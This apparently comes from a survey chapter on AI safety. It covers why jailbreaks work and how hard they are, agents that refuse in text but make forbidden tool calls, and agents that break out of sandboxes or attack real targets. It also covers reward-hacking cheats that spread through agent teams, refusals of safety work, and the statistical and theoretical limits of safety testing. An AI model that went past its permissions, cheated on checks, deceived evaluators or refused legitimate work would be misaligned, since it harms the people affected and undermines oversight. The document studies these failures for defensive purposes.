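*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations of why jailbreaks work, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction that looks harmless in itself.

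The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is far more varied, so a model can understand requests in forms that its safety examples never included. It may answer harmful requests in those forms as if they were ordinary ones.

The formula for perfect preference training, from the first section, helps to show the difference. Let $H$ be the number of points that an answer to a harmful request gains over a refusal for being helpful, and $S$ the number it loses for being harmful. If the frozen copy of the model complies and refuses equally often, then

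$$\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = e^{(H-S)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and the invented values $H = 1$ and $S = 2$, the model complies about once in 22,000 requests. An attack based on competing objectives adds other penalties for refusing. If that raises $H$ to 2.5, the model complies 99.3% of the time. An attack based on mismatched generalisation puts the request in a form for which the model never learned the penalty for harm, so the model acts as if $S$ were zero and almost always complies. A larger penalty for harm would help against competing objectives but cause more over-refusal. It would have no effect on inputs where the model doesn't apply the penalty.

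Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of harmful prompts, including all 32 from the companies' own safety testing. In one check, they kept the form of an attack but reversed its instructions, and the model gave no harmful answers. This suggests that the conflict between instructions caused the failure, not merely the prompt's unusual form.

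Both models are long obsolete, but Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train for, and a larger model may gain new abilities faster than safety training can cover them. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Recent evidence supports mismatched generalisation in particular. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. A model that had learned to resist particular patterns, rather than a general rule against the harm, would be vulnerable to a combination it had never seen.

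### How much effort an attack takes

The broadest evidence on jailbreaks comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The answers they obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

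Despite that record, the effort needed to break a system has increased a great deal. UK AISI tested two systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Needing seven hours of expert work would stop many casual users, but not a determined group. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can also share it with people who lack the skill to develop their own.

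Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of UK AISI, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Even within one topic, UK AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. A developer's claim that a model is hard to break may therefore be accurate for the topic the developer defended but be weak evidence about other topics.

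More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so a linear fit on GPQA score explains less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. This fits Wei and colleagues' prediction, but a direct test would compare larger and smaller models after the same safety training, and these models came from developers who put different amounts of work into safety.

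Newer results show both stronger defences and better attacks. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By then, the institute had jailbroken every model it had tested. Attacking the strongest systems had taken many hours of expert work, some of which automation could replace.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports July 2026 tests of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the group tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold.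 The result for the two strongest models doesn't contradict UK AISI's record, since attacks that fail on one budget might succeed on a larger one.

### What training contributes and what filters contribute

All these figures describe complete systems. UK AISI credits the improvement to better safety training (such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment), separate programs that monitor conversations, and more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains to investment in classifiers or extra training, not to more capable models. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours therefore doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

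The model that lasted five hours on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other topics had the same parameters in both tests. UK AISI notes that developers may design a monitoring model to catch only one kind of harm. If a biology filter accounts for most of the five hours, then 10 minutes is closer to what refusal training alone provides. But the developer may also have trained the model more thoroughly on biology, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to a filter.

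Davies reports that open-weight models, which attackers can run without filters, were about 15 times easier to break than closed systems. This suggests that filters help, but their absence doesn't explain all of the difference. Attackers can also remove an open model's refusals, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

Training can make a clear difference even without a filter, as it did against paid attackers in the IH-Challenge experiment, but that experiment tested simple rules, not dangerous knowledge. An equally clear answer for biological misuse would require attacking the same model with and without its filters.

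### Refusing in words and acting through tools

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in writing has done what its developers wanted, but an agent can write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call, so evaluators need to check an agent's tool calls as well as its text.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from conversation to action. They gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, in areas such as finance and healthcare, once as ordinary chat and once with tools available. Twenty short programs checked the tool calls for forbidden actions, such as making a trade without the required approval. These programs raised false alarms in 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

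Their main measure leaves out requests that a model would have answered anyway. If $R$ is the set of requests that the model refused in chat, the measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests in } R \text{ that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{all requests in } R}.$$

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat ($\Delta$) | $\Delta$ with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
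| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

(The third column averages over three kinds of system prompt. The last column covers only the kind that reminded the model about safety.)

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on a request it had refused. A chat test would not have shown that difference. Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

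Only the tool-mode requests named particular tools, so the difference between tool mode and chat may be partly due to wording. All five models are also fairly small and open, so the results may not apply to the strongest closed models.

Closed models can show the same behaviour. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models from leading developers in invented workplaces with dummy tools, where users tried to obtain protected data such as patient records. With a plain system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models made none in 21% to 33%. A safety reminder raised these figures to 95% for Claude and 38% to 73% for the others.

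Even with the reminder, models made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. The mismatch was worst when the system prompt encouraged tool use. Of the runs that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ended with a refusal, 79.3% included a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude. Some models may have looked at the data before deciding that they shouldn't share it. Refusing after the call does limited damage if the tool only reads a record, but it is too late if the tool has already sent an email or moved money.

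Cartagena and Teixeira warn against reading Claude's lead as better judgement. Claude used no tools in 74% of runs with the plain prompt, and in runs where a model did call a tool, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Their warning seems a little harsh on Claude, because these requests were attempts to misuse the tools, and making no call was a correct response. A model that refused every such request before acting would be excluded from a comparison limited to runs with tool calls.

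A model can recognise an attack and still make a forbidden call. In one failed run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was trying to manipulate it and that it should not help to bypass security. It then decided that the tools had their own access controls, which could settle whether the user had permission, and requested four production passwords and keys. Separate software blocked the requests in that run, but nothing would have stopped them in runs without it. In 222 of the 254 runs where Claude made a forbidden call, a rough keyword analysis found that it had identified the attack in its reasoning.

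#### Why refusals don't carry over

Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations, using a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, similar to the refusal direction in the previous section. When tools were available, the signal along this direction was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86.

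Raising the refusal signal to the level it had reached in chat removed 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all. When they still made a call, it was usually unsafe. A weak refusal signal therefore explains part of the problem, but strengthening it doesn't teach a model to use its tools safely.

Training on written refusals can also change how models use tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. In three combinations of model and training recipe, this reduced harmful calls while the models still made 94.9% to 99.0% of harmless ones. Two other models, Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, stopped using tools for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens. The experiment used only one random seed, so another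 run might give different results.

Adding tools to the safety training is a more direct remedy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that almost all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. They think this largely explains why those models sometimes behaved badly as agents. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training conversations, the model improved faster on tests of agent behaviour. The benefit was small but significant, even though none of the requests required the tools.

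### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent can also cause harm when no user asks for anything harmful. The quickest way to finish a job may be one its user did not authorise, such as using a password the agent found in another folder.

Anthropic tests whether models will break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment, by deliberately leaving gaps in it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Because the sandbox had gaps, these rates mainly reflect the models' behaviour rather than the strength of the barrier. A drop of this size is good evidence that developers can change such behaviour between versions.

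However, the figure for Mythos 5.2 may be too favourable. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in a British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model is more careful when it expects a test, a low rate in the test could overstate how careful it will be elsewhere.

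Mythos 5 also went beyond its task outside Anthropic's own tests. In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents based on seven models cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, as Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the others. Neither model was on sale in the configuration tested, so the rate doesn't apply directly to customers.

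In a larger incident, around 700 OpenAI agents that were trying to beat a test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on anyway. Like the agents that wrote down a company rule and then broke it, they recognised the limit before they crossed it.

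#### Mixed results for OpenAI's newer models

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, reviewers flagged 34 serious cases for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a service credential and used it to read Slack messages.

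But in its own simulations, UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which target software that other programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct, because a new model can behave better than earlier ones in office work and worse in a hacking exercise.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's results point to narrow training that fixed particular symptoms and left the underlying problem in place. On one test that tempted models to misbehave, the failure rate fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra, but in realistic work settings Astra did only two to three times better. This explanation is plausible, but a model could also get a perfect score because the temptation in the test was obvious. Real work contains more borderline cases, where even a well-trained model would make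 some mistakes.

Developers can't assume that a new model will behave as well as its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it had permission to do and the other of whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI found the problem in testing before release, but its training had not prevented it.

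### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study what happens when an agent can see that a teammate has cheated.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated when they worked alone.

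In teams, agents could read a shared record that showed whether the system had accepted their teammates' code. Once an accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In one experiment, Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
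| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, compared with 4 of 68 without it. This looks like competing objectives without an attacker. The instructions still prohibited cheating, but the sentence about visible tests made passing them seem more important.

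Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration, so a "rejected" label would remove the permission but leave working code in view.

The effect on later work depended on what the agent could still see. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents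 followed the rule. The models' parameters never changed, so a developer may be able to stop cheating from spreading by controlling what agents see.

Honest teammates could also limit cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated despite warnings.

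One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. Alignment training may explain part of the difference between it and the other models, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. The copying rates may not hold for ordinary work, because all the tasks were programming problems that an agent could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

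A Google DeepMind experiment shows that agents can start cheating without anyone planning it. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) assigned 100 agents to 71 mathematical conjectures in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Fake solutions spread to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although no human had alerted them. All 100 agents used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so identical training did not make them all respond the same way.

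Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. A company that plans to use a team of agents therefore has to test them as a team.

### Training on reasons

The strongest evidence that good behaviour can carry over to unfamiliar situations comes from Kutasov and colleagues' work at Anthropic. They studied fictional dilemmas in which an agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned the model on different datasets to see which reduced that rate.

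| Added training data | Amount | Unethical actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger dataset | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second row, the rate fell by only seven points, which is surprising because every example showed an agent turning down a temptation much like those in the test. The examples became far more effective when the agent explained its choice in terms of values. Both datasets showed the same kind of right action, so the explanations seem to have made most of the difference.

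The advice dataset worked with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas, and it looked much less like the test. In its conversations, a person faces a dilemma and the model helps them think it through, but has no tools and takes no action itself. The quality of the answers mattered greatly. Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions in the test was 19%.

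A low score on one test could still come from narrow learning, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in the broader assessment. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

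Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation. One sign is that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. It seems to have learned to associate good behaviour partly with a particular character. To change what the model falls back on, the researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Blackmail in the test fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

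In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they trained models on documents about the intended behaviour before the usual fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. An explanation given beforehand therefore helps determine what a model learns from the fine-tuning examples.

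In these experiments, Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models from 2025, and their dilemmas did not include an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. They also don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating, so their results are limited evidence about the behaviour in Vaid's experiments.

Models can also be too cautious in unfamiliar situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four leading models as coding assistants on AI safety research. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. Someone who counted only harmful actions would see these refusals as success.

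Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results in the earlier paper. Their first attempt generalised poorly even to a test that closely resembled the training data, and they found better methods only by trying many datasets and measuring the results. Developers still can't predict from a dataset alone how well training on it will generalise. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful action.

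## Why a low failure rate is not a guarantee

A bank that wanted Claude Opus 4.5 to send payments would have to decide whether the model's perfect score on Anthropic's test dilemmas is good enough. The argument for putting a check outside the model has four premises:

1. A trained model's compliance is a tendency, and its strength varies with the input.
2. Some actions are so costly, or so often attempted, that rare failures matter.
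3. No present test or proof bounds a large model's failures over all inputs.
4. A check whose verdict doesn't depend on the model's cooperation can bound what the model does.

If all four premises are true, a potentially damaging or very frequent action needs an outside check, however well the developer has trained the model. Training is still useful, because the check has less to catch when the model rarely attempts a forbidden action. One such check is the code that discards any email with an outside address, though how well a real check works depends on how people build it. The other three premises are about the model, and each faces a serious objection.

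### The same parameters, different behaviour

Earlier results support the claim that compliance varies with the input. Attacks on one model took hours to succeed when they concerned biological misuse but only minutes on other topics, even though the model's parameters were the same. Agents broke rules far more often when the rules appeared in an internal document than when the user stated them.

A critic might object to the word "tendency", because a trained network is a fixed function that computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same tokens. Software usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities, but a developer can make it always take the most probable one. Apart from small rounding differences, the model then gives the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, like any other program. Ordinary programs also behave differently on different inputs,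 and they have bugs.

The critic is right about randomness, but removing it doesn't solve the problem. A model can be repeatable and still refuse one wording of a request every time while always complying with another. An attacker might even prefer such a model, because a prompt that works once will work every time.

The difference between an ordinary program and a model is clearest when the program is short. An engineer who reads the few lines that compare an email's recipient with a staff list can tell which addresses they will reject, including addresses that nobody has tried. Nobody can yet read the exceptions to a rule from a model's billions of parameters. This is a reason to prefer a short, readable check to relying on a model to follow the rule. But a large program can also contain a flaw that nobody notices for years, so this is not a reason to trust every program more than a model.

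### Rare failures and repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt makes a model break its rule, and suppose that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Paid attackers succeeded in 0.4% of their attempts against OpenAI's IH-Challenge model. At that rate, an attacker making independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, a 50% chance in 173, and a 98% chance in 1,000.

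| Chance per attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 18% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.04% | 2% | 33% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 63% |

The last column matters to any company with many customers, even if none of them is an attacker. Longer tasks also give a model more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about persistent models. During limited internal use of such a model, the company saw failures that its existing evaluations had not caught.

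Real attempts are not independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be higher or lower than the formula gives. It is lower when failures are clustered. Suppose one rule in ten breaks on 4% of attempts and the other nine never break, so the average is still 0.4%. Fifty attempts on a randomly chosen rule then have an 8.7% chance of breaking it instead of 18%, and more attempts can never raise that chance above 10%. Failures were probably clustered in the IH-Challenge test too, where an average of 52 attempts per task broke 11.7% of tasks, while the formula gives 19%.

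An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 0.4% and grows by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 77%. Attackers can also learn from each other. Once someone publishes a prompt that works, the next person's first attempt may succeed against every copy of the model. The 18% figure is probably too high where failures cluster and nobody is looking for them, and too low for a determined attacker, so it is not a forecast for any particular agent.

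#### When a rare failure matters

Most failures cost little, so a low failure rate is often good enough. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and gets one in 100,000 wrong. If each mistake costs £50, the company loses about £500 a year, and a new control could easily cost more. If the agent makes a million changes a year to customer databases at the same failure rate, and each mistake costs £1 million, the company loses about £10 million a year. A low failure rate is therefore not enough when the expected yearly loss is still large, or when nobody can undo the damage from a failure.

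A few failures can disrupt the work of even an organisation that expects them. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents acted against real targets in a small number of runs. The institute then paused its highest-risk evaluations until it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By October it could resume most of its testing.

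#### Human staff are fallible too

Companies let employees send payments and read private records, although every employee sometimes makes mistakes and some are dishonest. It may seem unreasonable to require a guarantee that a model won't fail when nobody requires one for a clerk. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the clerk, replacing the clerk makes the company safer.

A low failure rate is a good reason to use the model, but it does little to justify removing the controls. Companies already limit what staff can do, with payment caps, second signatures and locked cabinets, because they know that people fail. A model that takes over a clerk's job should have at least the same limits as the clerk.

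Models also fail differently from staff. A trick that fools one clerk may not fool another, but copies of a model have identical parameters, so a trick that works on one is likely to work on the rest. A clerk who received 50 strange requests for the same password would probably report them. If those requests came in separate conversations, a model would have no record of the earlier ones unless a developer had added memory or monitoring across conversations.

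A human reviewer doesn't remove the problem of repetition either. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated a compromised agent that kept asking a person to approve harmful actions. With no other control in place, 92.6% of episodes ended in a severe action, even when the simulated reviewer never tired and later requests were no harder to judge than earlier ones, because a small chance of missing each request added up. The reviewer's error rate was an assumption, so the result illustrates how errors accumulate but doesn't measure how real reviewers perform. Automatic denial after a fixed number of requests limited the damage because it capped the number of requests, $n$, that the reviewer could wrongly approve.

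### What a clean test can show

A company might hope to show by testing that its model's failure rate is too small to matter. Suppose it runs $n$ random tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

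The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives $3/n$ as an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of test runs of length $n$ would have no failures.

The rule comes from older fields. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how medical researchers use such bounds for complications that have not yet occurred. If all 30 patients survive an operation, the true death rate could still be nearly 10%. As *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes, Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that demonstrating a very small failure probability takes a very large number of trials.

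To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million tests without a failure. For a chatbot with an automatic judge, that is expensive but possible. If each test takes an agent an hour, the tests take more than 340 years of running time, although a company could run many at once. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tests.

Safety benchmarks are still useful despite these limits. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that, but it shows very little about rarer failures. Suppose a developer wants to know whether training has cut a model's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would pass all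 520 tests 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would pass them all 77% of the time. If the developer thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, a clean result should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to only 56%.

Published failure rates of zero can be hard to use in such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared near-zero results from several developers and found that their totals counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks that a model could try 30 times each. In its Gemini report, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these totals can simply replace $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is even less informative, because it may be rounded. Even exactly zero failures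 in ten tests would be compatible with a true rate of 26%.

#### When the bound fails

The rule of three holds only if the tests are random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. The tests must also be independent, so 1,000 rewordings of one request can't count as 1,000 tests. The judge must detect every failure, and the model must behave the same way in the test as it does elsewhere.

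A failure rate measured on random prompts does not apply to an attacker, who chooses which prompts to send. Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a company's agent reveal its customer list. Three million random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing every such prompt. The company could correctly report that the failure rate on random prompts is below one in a million, while an attacker who knew one of the bad prompts would succeed every time. More random tests would tighten the bound on failures in ordinary use, but would not limit the attacker's success rate.

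Even without an attacker, a model may behave differently in a test than in use, because models now often suspect they are being tested, as the AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

#### Testing with better attacks

Kaur shows that searching for weaknesses can be far more informative than testing random prompts. Suppose a campaign of attacks would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

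This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks testing for rare harms is hopeless. But Kaur's 90% and 10% are only illustrative, and testers would need to know the real figures. If a campaign is equally likely to break safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence that a model is safe. Even a well-designed campaign provides evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and tools, but little about those who have more. The search also can't cover every prompt, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of just 20 tokens.

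### A theorem about prompts

Since testing can't cover every input, researchers have also studied mathematically whether training could ever make a model safe against all prompts. The best-known negative result comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They describe a model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

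$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the text of a prompt $s$ is more probable under the bad part than under the good one, the odds of the bad part rise:

$$\text{odds after the prompt} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

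Suppose each sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds by about $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how easily the two parts can be told apart. Then the odds become even after roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that brings the model's average behaviour within any small distance $\epsilon$ of the bad level, with length

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

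For two mild behaviours in Meta's Llama models, they estimated $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\ln(1/\alpha)=30$, the bad part has a weight of about one in ten trillion. If $\beta$ is 5, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the bad part's odds by 148, so six sentences make the two parts equally likely. If training made the bad part a million times rarer, the prompt would have to be longer by less than three sentences.

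The theorem also covers some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour makes the required attack longer, roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Having the model write 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the required attack when $\beta$ is 5.

#### How much the assumptions carry

The proof needs more than a tiny chance of a harmful answer. It assumes that the model contains a bad part with non-zero weight, that this part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good part as the text gets longer. It also assumes that the model's parameters stay fixed and that the attacker can enter a long enough prompt.

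Real models may not satisfy these assumptions. A model might write an occasional harmful sentence without containing any part that behaves badly in every context. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they fine-tuned a separate copy to behave badly and used it as a substitute. The behaviour of Llama 2 13B Chat then deteriorated after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. This gives the theory some support, but the experiment tested traits such as disagreeableness, and the models are now several generations old. The result may not hold for harmful instructions that require expert knowledge.

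Under the theorem, attacking a better aligned model requires a longer prompt, so limiting prompt length could be a defence. But the estimated lengths are so short that the limit might also rule out most useful requests. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that preference training makes the bad part rarer but easier to distinguish, which would shorten the required prompt.

Later theory is also conditional. The limit in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies to every training algorithm, but only for a fixed reward and a fixed base model. These results give a reason to doubt that making bad behaviour rarer will eventually make it impossible, but because they are conditional, they don't prove that every future model must be unsafe.

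### What proofs about networks cover today

Formal verification aims to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can already do this for some neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs.

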